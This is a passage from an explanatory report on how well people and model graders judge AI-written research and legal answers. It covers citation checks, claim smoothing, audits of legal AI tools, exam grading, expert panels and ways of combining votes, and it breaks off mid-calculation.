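The same grader identified the claims, judged the quotations and searched for the missing evidence, so its mistakes could affect all three steps. Its verdicts on the quotations agreed well with those of two people on 70 cases (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81), but both people were authors of the paper.

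Research agents make similar mistakes. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three systems in which several agents search, take notes and pass them to a coordinating agent. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the coordinating agent introduced about 85% of the errors in the final reports. Roughly 31% of those errors were statements that its notes did not support. In the rest, the notes supported the statement, but the agent left out some or all of the citations or relied on notes that had none.

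The researchers' automatic labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, poor citation recall can come from careless referencing as well as invented facts, and a single score does not distinguish the two.

### Claim smoothing

A report's conclusion can also be supported by some of the evidence it cites but be firmer or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. A grader who looks for one supporting passage may well find it and stop checking.

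One report discussed a way for several institutions to train a shared AI model without pooling their data. It claimed that the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data "while strictly preserving" their privacy boundaries. According to the researchers' summary of the evidence, the method reduces the problem, but performance still falls as the data differ more, and privacy attacks remain possible. A grader given only the evidence of improvement might pass the claim. The researchers' grader was also given the limitations, and it gave the claim the worst possible score.

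To find such cases, Singha Roy and colleagues first extract a report's main conclusions. For each one, a model searches the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another search looks for exceptions, limits and contrary results. A model grader reads both sets of evidence and scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing. On ResearcherBench, the largest of their four sets of questions, the results were:

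| System | Conclusions with material smoothing |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% |
| QUEST | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% |

These percentages may be too high. Two people scored 73 conclusions and gave the same score only 58% of the time. One of them agreed with 62% of the grader's verdicts of material smoothing. The difference between the GPT-5.6 models and Gemini is probably too large to be explained by the grader's strictness alone.

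One likely cause is that the agents barely read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and worked mostly from short search excerpts, while Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. An excerpt may include a study's main result but leave out limitations that appear several pages later.

The researchers then gave both models the full cited documents, along with instructions to match their claims to the strength of the evidence. Material smoothing fell from 29% to 12% of conclusions for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The documents and the instructions each helped much less on their own.

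Instructions also failed to prevent overstatement in the study of Spanish plume papers. Al Kalbani and colleagues told three tools, which had every paper, not to call anything a consensus unless the papers demonstrated it. All three still overstated how much the literature agreed, and one described an "absolute consensus".

Tools can also misinterpret papers they quote accurately. In a separate task, the tools made a database of the 102 papers with a quotation from each. Every quotation from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code was genuine, but Codex classified 79% of the papers that mention the plume only in passing as discussing it substantially, and Claude Code did so for 40%.

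### When the source is wrong, outdated or one-sided

The main objection to citation checking, which Huang and colleagues also raise, is that an accurately cited source may itself be outdated or disputed. In the Spanish plume study, one synthesis wrongly described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as did several of the 102 papers. The original 1968 definition describes warm, *dry* air above a moist layer. A specialist who knew the term's history caught the error, but a citation checker comparing the synthesis with one of those papers would have missed it.

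Sources also go out of date. A dose may match a guideline that a newer edition has replaced, and a legal claim may match a judgment that a higher court has overturned.

An agent may also cite a one-sided selection of sources without anyone intending it. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five tools to find the Spanish plume papers on their own. Together the tools found 78% of the papers published since 2020, but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Limited access explained much of what they missed. After the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex found 82 of the 102 papers, up from 42, and Claude Code found 79, up from 15.

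A report based on easily available papers could cite each one accurately and still miss older work that contradicts them. Catching this requires checking the report's claims against the wider literature, as a later section describes.

Finally, a citation checker can't verify an uncited claim because there is no source to compare it with. Citation recall counts such claims as failures whether or not they are true.

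Citation checking is still worth doing first. Non-experts and software can do much of it, which leaves specialists more time to judge whether the sources are sound and what the report leaves out. If the cited page doesn't support a claim, the citation gives readers no reason to believe it. Someone should then look for better evidence before calling the claim false, and remove the claim if they find none. For Claude Opus 5, that search usually succeeded.

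### Do readers check the citations?

Citations may even discourage checking. Peng and Feng hypothesize that when checking takes a lot of effort, readers may see a citation as a sign that they can stop, but they have not tested this.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians who judged that a citation supported a clinical AI system's answer were more likely to defer to it, even when it was wrong. The researchers argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, but an outdated or mistaken source could. Wrong answers were uncommon, and the researchers did not experimentally vary how well the citations supported the answers, so the study can't show that apparent support caused the physicians to defer.

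Specialists often overlook faulty citations too. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had ten scientists read a model's answers about the scientists' own papers. Without prompting, only one noticed fabricated citation details, such as wrong authors, titles or dates, and that scientist happened to see a mistake in their own name. Eight found such errors when they used a checklist that asked about them, although reading the answers a second time may also have helped.

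## Legal answers graded by lawyers and by models

Lawyers back up most statements about the law with citations, which graders can check. But a court decision can be real, on topic and accurately quoted and still fail to support a claim. Its authority depends on which court wrote it, which part of the text decided the case, and whether a later court rejected it. A grader without legal training will miss many of these problems.

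Lexis+ AI, a research tool for lawyers, once generated the claim that when a driver can't produce identification, police may search places in the car where the driver might have put a wallet. It attributed the rule to a California case, *Arturo D.*, and cited a later case, *People v. Lopez*. Both cases are real and relevant, but the California Supreme Court overruled *Arturo D.* in *Lopez*, so the claim is wrong. A grader who searched *Lopez* for supporting text could find a description of the old rule and pass the answer.

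Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found this error and many like it in an audit of legal research tools:

| Cited case | What the tool wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Doo v. Packwood* | The court found a ban on running a grocery store in a building potentially unenforceable | A trial court found this, and the appeals court reversed it |
| *Bragg v. Linden Research* | The court recognized players' full rights in digital content they made in the game Second Life | The court was describing an announcement by the defendant |
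| *Byrd v. State* | A new Missouri law makes unauthorized sleeping on state land a misdemeanor | The Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in this case |

Passing remarks in court opinions cause a similar problem. Suppose a court decides a dispute about searching cars and adds that the same rule would probably apply to boats. The remark is dictum, meaning the court didn't need it to decide the case, so later courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. An answer that cites the case as settled law on boats is wrong, even though the remark appears in the opinion.

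### The audit of legal research tools

The Stanford-led team tested three tools that look up documents before answering: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. For comparison, it also tested GPT-4 without access to documents.

The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that varies by place or had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

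The graders decided whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether its citations supported it. The researchers illustrate the scheme with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Citation | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes | *Miranda v. Arizona*, on police questioning | Hallucinated |
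| Yes | None | Incomplete |
| No | Any or none | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | – | Incomplete |

A true statement with the wrong citation therefore counts as a hallucination. The standard is also stricter than requiring a source that supports the statement, because the source must be governing law in the right jurisdiction. But the scheme is lenient about completeness, since an answer that addresses only part of the question can still count as correct.

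| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in LLRX, a web journal for legal researchers.

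Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about the same share of all their answers, but Ask Practical Law AI searches only a library of practice guides and often gave no useful answer. Excluding incomplete answers, it hallucinated in nearly half of the rest, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

Length also affects the comparison, because a single false statement is enough to fail an answer. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a constant rate per word and its answers were as long as Westlaw's, its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26%. By this rough estimate, length could explain about half of the gap between the two.

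One of three graders scored each answer by hand. A fourth, who had only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and gave 41 of them (85.4%) the same final label. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts agreed almost as often, but their chance-corrected score was only 0.05. The legal graders scored higher because each of the three categories held a substantial share of the verdicts, so chance would have produced agreement on only about 37% of answers.

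The written criteria were evidently clear enough for a newcomer to apply. But with only 48 answers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%, so differences of a few points between tools mean little.

### The vendors' objections and newer tests

The vendors and the researchers disagreed about what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. After the audit's test period, it released a second version of its tool and explained, "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". In one interview, a Thomson Reuters executive also seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, complained that providers had neither defined the term precisely nor published hard evidence for their claims.

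A legal research tool can link to a real case and still mislead its users. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion.

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests to test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and granted access only after the team had released its first results. The team then added the tool to the study, where it had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

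The best objection to the audit today is its age. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) urges caution because the products tested appear to be older versions. The 17–33% range describes tools from spring 2024, so it shouldn't be quoted as a current error rate.

In a newer report by the evaluation company Vals AI, as summarized by LLRX, legal research tools from July 2025 scored 78–81% for accuracy. ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and a group of lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on questions that required a survey of all 50 states. These figures aren't comparable with the Stanford-led audit's because the questions and scoring differ. But the lawyers' score is a reason not to treat one lawyer's answer as a reference label.

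In a randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, 127 law students completed legal tasks with or without AI. Those who used an AI tool that searches legal documents introduced about as many hallucinations as those without AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview, which did not search them, wrote better analysis but introduced more hallucinations.

Overruled law continued to cause errors. In an administrative law exam, OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, which governed how far courts should defer to government agencies. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended.

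### The Polish judges' exam

Magesh and colleagues graded everything by hand because they considered automated checks unsuitable for work that depends heavily on legal authority. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared human and automated grading directly.

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, on the chamber's 2025 qualifying exam. Each model had to write a judgment under the same time limit as human candidates. Passing required at least 50 of 100 points and no fundamental errors. The official examining committee failed all three models.

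The researchers then gave GPT-4o the judgments, the scoring criteria and the correct legal analysis, and told it to grade like a senior judge. Each cell below gives the committee's score first and GPT-4o's second:

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
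| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Flow of logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three comfortably. It also barely distinguished between them, although the committee considered Bielik's judgment far worse than the others.

The gap was widest on legal provisions, where GPT-4o gave 28 points to every judgment and the committee gave none. Karp and colleagues say it was also among the widest on the flow of logic, but the table shows an average gap of only about five points there, compared with about 21 on the facts, the second-widest. Even the comparison on logic is doubtful, because GPT-4o was instructed to grade the corresponding criterion on whether the final ruling was precise, clear and enforceable, not on whether the reasoning was sound.

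GPT-4o did notice one of the most important errors. A bidder had submitted an incomplete document, and the correct analysis was that the public body should have asked for the missing material under Article 107(2) of the procurement law instead of rejecting the bid. Bielik relied on Article 107(3), which restricts such additions. GPT-4o pointed out that Bielik should have considered 107(2), but called this "a minor discrepancy" and deducted only two points.

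GPT-4o missed other errors. GPT-4.1's judgment named a panel of several members when the case called for a single member. The correct analysis covered this point, but GPT-4o's comments on the judgment's construction were about section headings.

The committee members were also impressed at first. They told the researchers that the judgments looked legally valid at a glance and that they noticed the faults on closer reading. GPT-4o evidently didn't check the judgments closely enough, even though it had the correct analysis.

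The experiment is too small to establish how generous model graders are. It used three judgments on a single case, and the only model grader was GPT-4o, from 2024, with one prompt. Exam rules made blind grading impossible, so the committee knew that AI had written the judgments, and this may have lowered the scores it gave. GPT-4o didn't grade any human candidates, so we can't tell whether it would have given almost everyone about 88. Its prompt also left out the rule that a fundamental error means failure.

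These limits make the exact scores uncertain, but they probably can't explain gaps of 51 to 77 points. The committee's main complaints, such as citations to provisions that don't exist, are also easy to verify.

### Asking the grader smaller questions

GPT-4o probably graded generously partly because it had to turn a long judgment into a few broad scores. In two other projects, the grader makes smaller decisions.

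The first is *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, a grading tool from researchers at Robin AI, a legal software company, and Amazon (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began by asking four lawyers how they review an answer. The lawyers said they separate it into assertions, check each one against the source, and then consider whether it is relevant and what is missing. LeMAJ has a model imitate this process. The model splits the answer into "legal data points", which are much like atomic claims, labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and lists important points that the answer omitted. The final scores are calculated from the proportions of these labels.

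When legal experts reviewed answers in this format, agreement between them rose by 11%. The automatic scores also matched lawyers' ratings more closely than 11 other measures did, but the match was loose. On questions about the company's own contracts, LeMAJ's relevance score had a correlation of 0.37 with the lawyers' ratings, accounting for only about 14% of their variation. That score measures relevance and completeness, not accuracy. Typically, more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so there were few chances to test whether the tool catches false statements.

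An example from the LeMAJ paper shows how splitting a legal answer into separate points can damage it. A user asks about a contract's payment terms and learns that invoices are due within 45 days unless the order form specifies otherwise. LeMAJ splits this into two points, marking the 45-day deadline as correct and the exception as irrelevant. But a customer whose order form sets a 30-day deadline needs the exception, because they would pay late if they relied on the 45-day deadline alone. Separating advice about an anticoagulant from the heart condition it depends on causes the same problem, which may arise more often in contracts and statutes because exceptions are common there.

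Lee, On and colleagues (2025) preserve more of these connections in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* by taking the structure from court judgments. They used a model to turn about 24,000 Korean judgments into trees of issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each.

In one case, a family sued an insurer for payment after a death. The question at the top of the tree is whether the insurer must pay. That depends on whether the death was an accident under the policy, which depends on whether the cause was external (such as choking) or an existing illness. A model predicts the outcome from the facts and explains its reasoning. The grader then checks whether the model raised each issue and reached the court's conclusion.

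A correct final order earns five points. Covering the issues earns up to two more, and resolving them correctly earns up to three. Suppose the tree has four issues below the top. A model that gets the order right, mentions three issues and resolves two of them correctly would score

5 + 2 × 3/4 + 3 × 2/4 = 8 out of 10

Seven licensed Korean lawyers, working in two independent groups, graded 44 answers. Agreement between the two groups' scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.87. Agreement with the lawyers was between 0.62 and 0.74 for models from OpenAI and Google, but only 0.20 for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Half of the points depend on whether the final order is right, which leaves little room for interpretation and probably raises all these figures.

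The model the researchers examined most closely tended to grade too generously, as GPT-4o did in Poland. It gave credit when an answer used a legal concept that resembled the court's but had a different meaning, a mistake a layperson could easily make too.

The researchers also gave the models the whole court judgment and had them grade on a plain scale from 0 to 10. The models agreed with one another less on this scale than when they used the issue trees. No lawyers used the plain scale, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trees made the models' grades more accurate or only more consistent.

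A third project offers some support for giving graders detailed guidance. Chlapanis and colleagues found that model graders on a Greek bar exam benchmark matched experts only when the models had rubrics tied to specific passages in annotated answers, according to *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026).

Issue trees need a court judgment on the same facts, and a client with a new problem doesn't have one. Lee and colleagues also excluded cases in which the judge had discretion over the outcome, such as the length of a prison sentence. Lawyers would probably agree less on those cases.

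### When legally trained graders are the standard

Raina and colleagues' own study shows how hard it can be to test a model grader against people. GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights using three prompts. Three senior law students, trained in the court's case law and supervised by an expert, graded its analyses of 22 cases.

The students first marked whether each analysis included the court's four steps. The court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. The students agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two graders, was only 0.14. They marked the step as present in about 98% of their verdicts, so they would have agreed nearly as often by chance.

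The three students then rated how thorough each step was on a five-point scale. Their ratings were within a point of each other 87% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09. The researchers attribute the low alpha to the narrow range of ratings, most of which were 4 or 5. That explanation is fair, but the individual ratings are still a poor guide to which of two analyses is better. The students' averages can support a comparison between prompts, because all three ranked the prompts in the same order.

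GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also graded the analyses. Their agreement with one another on thoroughness (an alpha of 0.41) was much higher than the students', but their correlations with the students' average rating were only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model graders are consistent but not a valid substitute for people.

The second half of that conclusion is hard to establish with these data. If individual ratings have an alpha of 0.09, the reliability of an average of three is roughly

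3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a perfect grader's scores would correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 is closer to the best possible result than it looks. The models may share a mistaken idea of good legal reasoning, as the researchers suspect, but the students' ratings are too noisy to show whether they do.

The students used the court's reasoning as a reference, but it was also an imperfect standard. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, the court accepted that the interference was lawful after noting that neither side disputed this. GPT-5.4 had not seen the parties' submissions and couldn't have known that the point was undisputed, so some of its mismatch with the court came from missing information rather than poor reasoning.

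Grading only the outcome would avoid these disputes, but it would miss bad reasoning. Analyses that correctly predicted the court's decision averaged 4.27 for thoroughness, compared with 4.20 for those that got it wrong. In the Polish exam, the committee considered Claude's ruling largely correct but still failed the judgment because of its reasoning.

People agree more easily when they can compare an answer with an official one. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested models on fire-safety questions that the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers, who were not legal specialists, used the agency's replies to grade GPT-4o's answers as correct or incorrect. Their kappa was 0.88. GPT-4o then graded the answers too:

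| | Researchers: correct | Researchers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

GPT-4o rejected about 97% of the answers that the researchers considered wrong (27.1 of 28.0), even though it had written them. The few it wrongly accepted included generic answers that omitted a necessary detail, such as the role of the Ministry of National Defense. It was more often too strict than too lenient, rejecting 15% of the answers that the researchers accepted.

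The same model, GPT-4o, had been far too lenient on the Polish task. The two tasks differed in many ways, but the fire-safety task was much simpler. GPT-4o had to compare a short answer with an official reply and give a yes-or-no verdict, whereas on the Polish task it had to decide how much each mistake in a full judgment mattered.

Many of the wrongful rejections occurred when the agency's reply was brief and GPT-4o's answer gave more detail. The grader treated the official reply as complete and penalized additions that the researchers considered correct. Because the researchers relied on the same replies, they and GPT-4o could both have marked a correct answer wrong if the agency had misread a regulation.

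## Small expert panels in computer science and news

Most specialized questions have no official answer to grade against, so researchers often use a small expert panel's verdict as the reference label. Developers of AI that reads X-rays commonly treat the majority opinion of several readers as the truth, even though readers agree poorly on chest X-rays, according to *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*. A panel of two to fifteen experts can show which AI system people prefer or whether written rules are clear enough to follow, but it is much less reliable for judging whether a particular claim is true.

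### Five annotators and six research tools

ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, tests systems that write deep research reports on computer science questions. A model grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on coverage of the expected points, relevance, citation precision and citation recall, and the final score is the average of the four. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) checked these scores against people's judgments.

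Five annotators, four of them specialists in computer science and one in mathematics, earned about $31 an hour. For each comparison, an annotator read three reports on the same question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45–50 minutes. Two annotators judged each of 200 sets of reports, so the work took more than 300 hours and cost roughly $10,000.

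The 200 sets contain 600 pairs of reports. The two annotators gave the same verdict (first better, second better or tie) on only 55.0% of the pairs. With three possible verdicts, chance alone would produce agreement on at least a third of pairs, so chance-corrected agreement can't be much above 0.33.

Ties account for much of the disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if pairs where one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner earn half credit. But half credit on every pair without agreement would raise the total to only 77.5%. Full credit would fit the reported figure, and would mean that the annotators chose opposite winners on about 17% of pairs.

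The model grader agreed with the annotators on 51.6% of pairs, almost as often as they agreed with each other. But the annotators judged overall quality, so none of these figures measures how many false statements the reports contained.

### Why the ranking is more reliable than the verdicts

The annotators' medals and the grader's scores also produce two rankings of the six systems:

| System | Annotators' rank | Model grader's rank |
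|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute's own system | 1 | 1 |
| A smaller version of it | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI's deep research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.40 for whole systems and 0.25 for individual comparisons. Without Elicit, tau for systems rose to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where the annotators agreed.

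Rankings can be more reliable than the verdicts behind them because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose one system is better than another, but annotators prefer its report only 60% of the time. Over 40 independent comparisons, about as many as the study had for each pair of systems, the better system wins a majority about 87% of the time. Over 100, it wins a majority about 97% of the time. Each verdict still has a 40% chance of favoring the worse system, so a panel that ranks systems well may be a poor source of labels for individual answers.

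Adding annotators doesn't remove errors they all share. The researchers put every report into the same format to avoid favouring any system's style, but they suspect that this made Elicit's reports worse. If so, more annotators would only have confirmed Elicit's low rank.

Agreement also depends on which systems a study compares. On pairs from the best and worst systems, the annotators agreed with each other 73.1% of the time, and the grader agreed with them 83.7% of the time. On pairs from the two best systems, those figures were 55.3% and 43.4%. A developer could therefore make a grader look excellent by testing it on one strong system and one weak one.

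### Questions from the annotators' own specialties

The researchers had assigned those questions at random. In another test, the four computer scientists each judged reports on five questions in or near their specialties. Then all five annotators each wrote five questions on topics they knew very well and judged the reports on those. This time they also rated each report on the grader's four measures, which raised the time per set to about 90 minutes.

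| Agreement with the model grader | Question near the specialty | Annotator's own question |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Coverage of expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model grades more like someone with general knowledge of the field than like a specialist. These results are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. With only 60 and 75 pairs of reports, chance could easily produce a gap of eight points in overall preference. The questions and one of the systems also changed. And because only one annotator judged each question, the test can't show whether specialists agree with one another more than generalists do.

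Annotators then revisited 151 passages where they and the grader had disagreed about relevance, and saw any reasons the grader had given. They kept their own verdicts only 15–17% of the time. They were more likely to switch to the grader's verdict on questions near their specialty, and more likely to call the difference subjective on their own questions.

Annotators agreed with the grader much more often when asked about one quality at a time. Their overall preferences matched the grader's coverage scores on only about 25% of pairs, but their direct ratings of coverage matched on 58–60%. Overall preferences combine several qualities, which the annotators weighted differently. One annotator's medals mostly followed that annotator's own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed relevance and citation recall.

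### Written standards for news answers

If experts weight qualities differently, written standards might help them agree more. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has tried this with answers about politics and current events. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), the company charges a monthly fee, draws on more than 500 experts, and counts the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI search company, among its investors. Five people, all affiliated with Forum AI, wrote its benchmark paper, *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), so they have a commercial interest in showing that the approach works.

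The same five people describe the method in Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They interview senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence officials about why particular AI answers are good or bad. They use the interviews to write standards, which they revise until outside experts apply them consistently. Two specialists then label each test item independently, and a senior expert decides when they disagree. The team adjusts a model grader until it reproduces the expert labels, then tests it on items it hasn't seen.

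| Judgment | Agreement between experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | Model grader against final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, such as scholarly or commercial | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Whether a claim is factual | 0.39 | 0.75 |

The experts agreed with each other much more about neutrality than about facts. The neutrality standard is a flowchart with named rules and examples of passes and failures, so two people who follow it will often reach the same verdict, whether or not the rules capture what neutrality is. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere.

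The factual standard required more judgment. Experts were to mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and "true" otherwise, even when the claim was ambiguous. About 20% of the test claims were false. If individual experts used "false" about that often, an alpha of 0.39 means they agreed on roughly 80% of claims, compared with the 68% expected by chance.

Wilde and colleagues concluded from the experts' written reasons that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states openly say" the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could read the same speeches and disagree about how many countries make "most", or how blunt a diplomat has to be to say something "openly". This explanation is plausible, but Wilde and colleagues don't report how many disagreements had each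 cause. If it is right, a rule for words like "most" would improve agreement more than extra research would.

The expert labels may be too lenient. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had passed and the model grader had rejected. In 60% of these cases, the grader was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. The review didn't cover claims that both the experts and the grader had passed, so it can't show how many errors both missed.

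The grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is also uncertain. On the test claims, it disagreed with the final labels about a quarter of the time, mostly by rejecting claims that the experts had accepted. But it rejected only 0.9% to 4.3% of the claims in answers from four leading models, so the test claims were evidently much more contentious than usual. An answer fails if the grader rejects any of its claims, so even a few wrong rejections could affect the published results, in which 9% of GPT-5.5's answers and 41% of Claude Opus 4.7's contained a false claim.

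Goldfarb and colleagues argue that a capable model can't replace the experts' standards. They had two AI coding agents build source graders without those standards. Cohen's kappa for agreement with the experts on which sources were bad was 0.03 for one agent's grader, 0.30 for the other's, and 0.79 for Forum AI's. But the agents never saw the experts' definition of a bad source, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of expertise from the value of knowing the definition.

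### Fifteen engineers and a computed answer

Engineers agree far more when they check worked solutions to exam-style problems. EngTrace, a benchmark by Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), uses code templates to generate such problems and calculate the correct answer and every intermediate value. Fifteen engineers, three from each of five branches, labelled 300 solutions written by language models. All three engineers in a branch labelled each of its solutions.

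| What the engineers judged | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|
| Individual steps | 0.781 |
| Whether the solution reached each intermediate value | 0.880 |
| Final answer | 0.966 |

Each engineer later relabelled seven solutions without seeing the earlier labels, and the new labels agreed with the old ones with a kappa of 0.828. That is only slightly higher than the agreement between different engineers on steps, so the engineers seem to have applied much the same standard. They still disagreed on 255 steps, which then went to blind adjudication.

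The panel also reliably found errors in the templates. Gull and colleagues planted four faulty templates among the 30 in each branch, with errors such as a wrong constant or sign, and all three engineers in every branch rejected all four. The engineers had to solve an example by hand before they could see the official solution, which probably made them much less likely to accept a wrong number. Experts can't check a claim about the Security Council by calculation.

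### Votes, discussion and weights

A majority vote is the simplest way to reach one verdict when experts disagree. Pooling independent opinions often works well in medicine. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) merged the ranked diagnoses of two to nine physicians on online cases. Even pairs were more accurate than individuals, and groups of nonspecialists were more accurate than single specialists.

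But a group can do worse than its best member. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, pooled readings of spine X-rays were more accurate than the best reader's only when the readers were about equally accurate.

In a discussion, a person who noticed something can tell the others, but a confident or senior person can also sway them, as when Huang and colleagues' second annotators deferred to the first. The Delphi method is meant to let experts share what they noticed without that pressure. They answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's verdicts and reasons, and answer again, usually over several rounds.

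EngTrace used a similar procedure to approve its templates. The three engineers in each branch submitted verdicts before discussing them. When one of them rejected a template, all three reviewed it again, after a revision if the objection held up. After six rounds, every template had unanimous approval. In the first round, 22 templates received at least one rejection, but a majority rejected only 15, so a majority vote would have passed the other seven.

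A third approach gives more weight to graders who are more often right. Suppose one grader is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, whether a claim is true or false. The 90% grader calls a claim false and the other two call it true. If half of all claims are false and the graders make errors independently, the probability of these three votes is

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the claim is false

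0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the claim is true

The probability that the claim is false is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although the majority says it is true. Majority voting by these three graders would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the best grader alone. At least six 60% graders would have to agree with one another to outweigh the 90% grader.

The result depends heavily on how common false claims are. If only one claim in ten is false, the same votes make this one 31% likely to be false. "True" is then the better guess, but the claim is still worth rechecking because it is about three times as likely to be false as a typical one.

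### Estimating reliability without an answer key

In practice, researchers don't know figures like the 90% and the 60% in advance. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate them when the true answers are unknown. Its example was patient records, where several observers may record the same detail differently. The method starts with provisional labels, such as the majority votes, and uses them to estimate each observer's error rates. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to observers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

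A simpler calculation shows why this is possible. If errors are independent, the 90% grader will agree with each of the others on 58% of claims, and those two will agree with each other on 52%. For each pair, double the agreement and subtract 1, which gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The 90% grader's accuracy, p, then follows from the three agreement rates alone:

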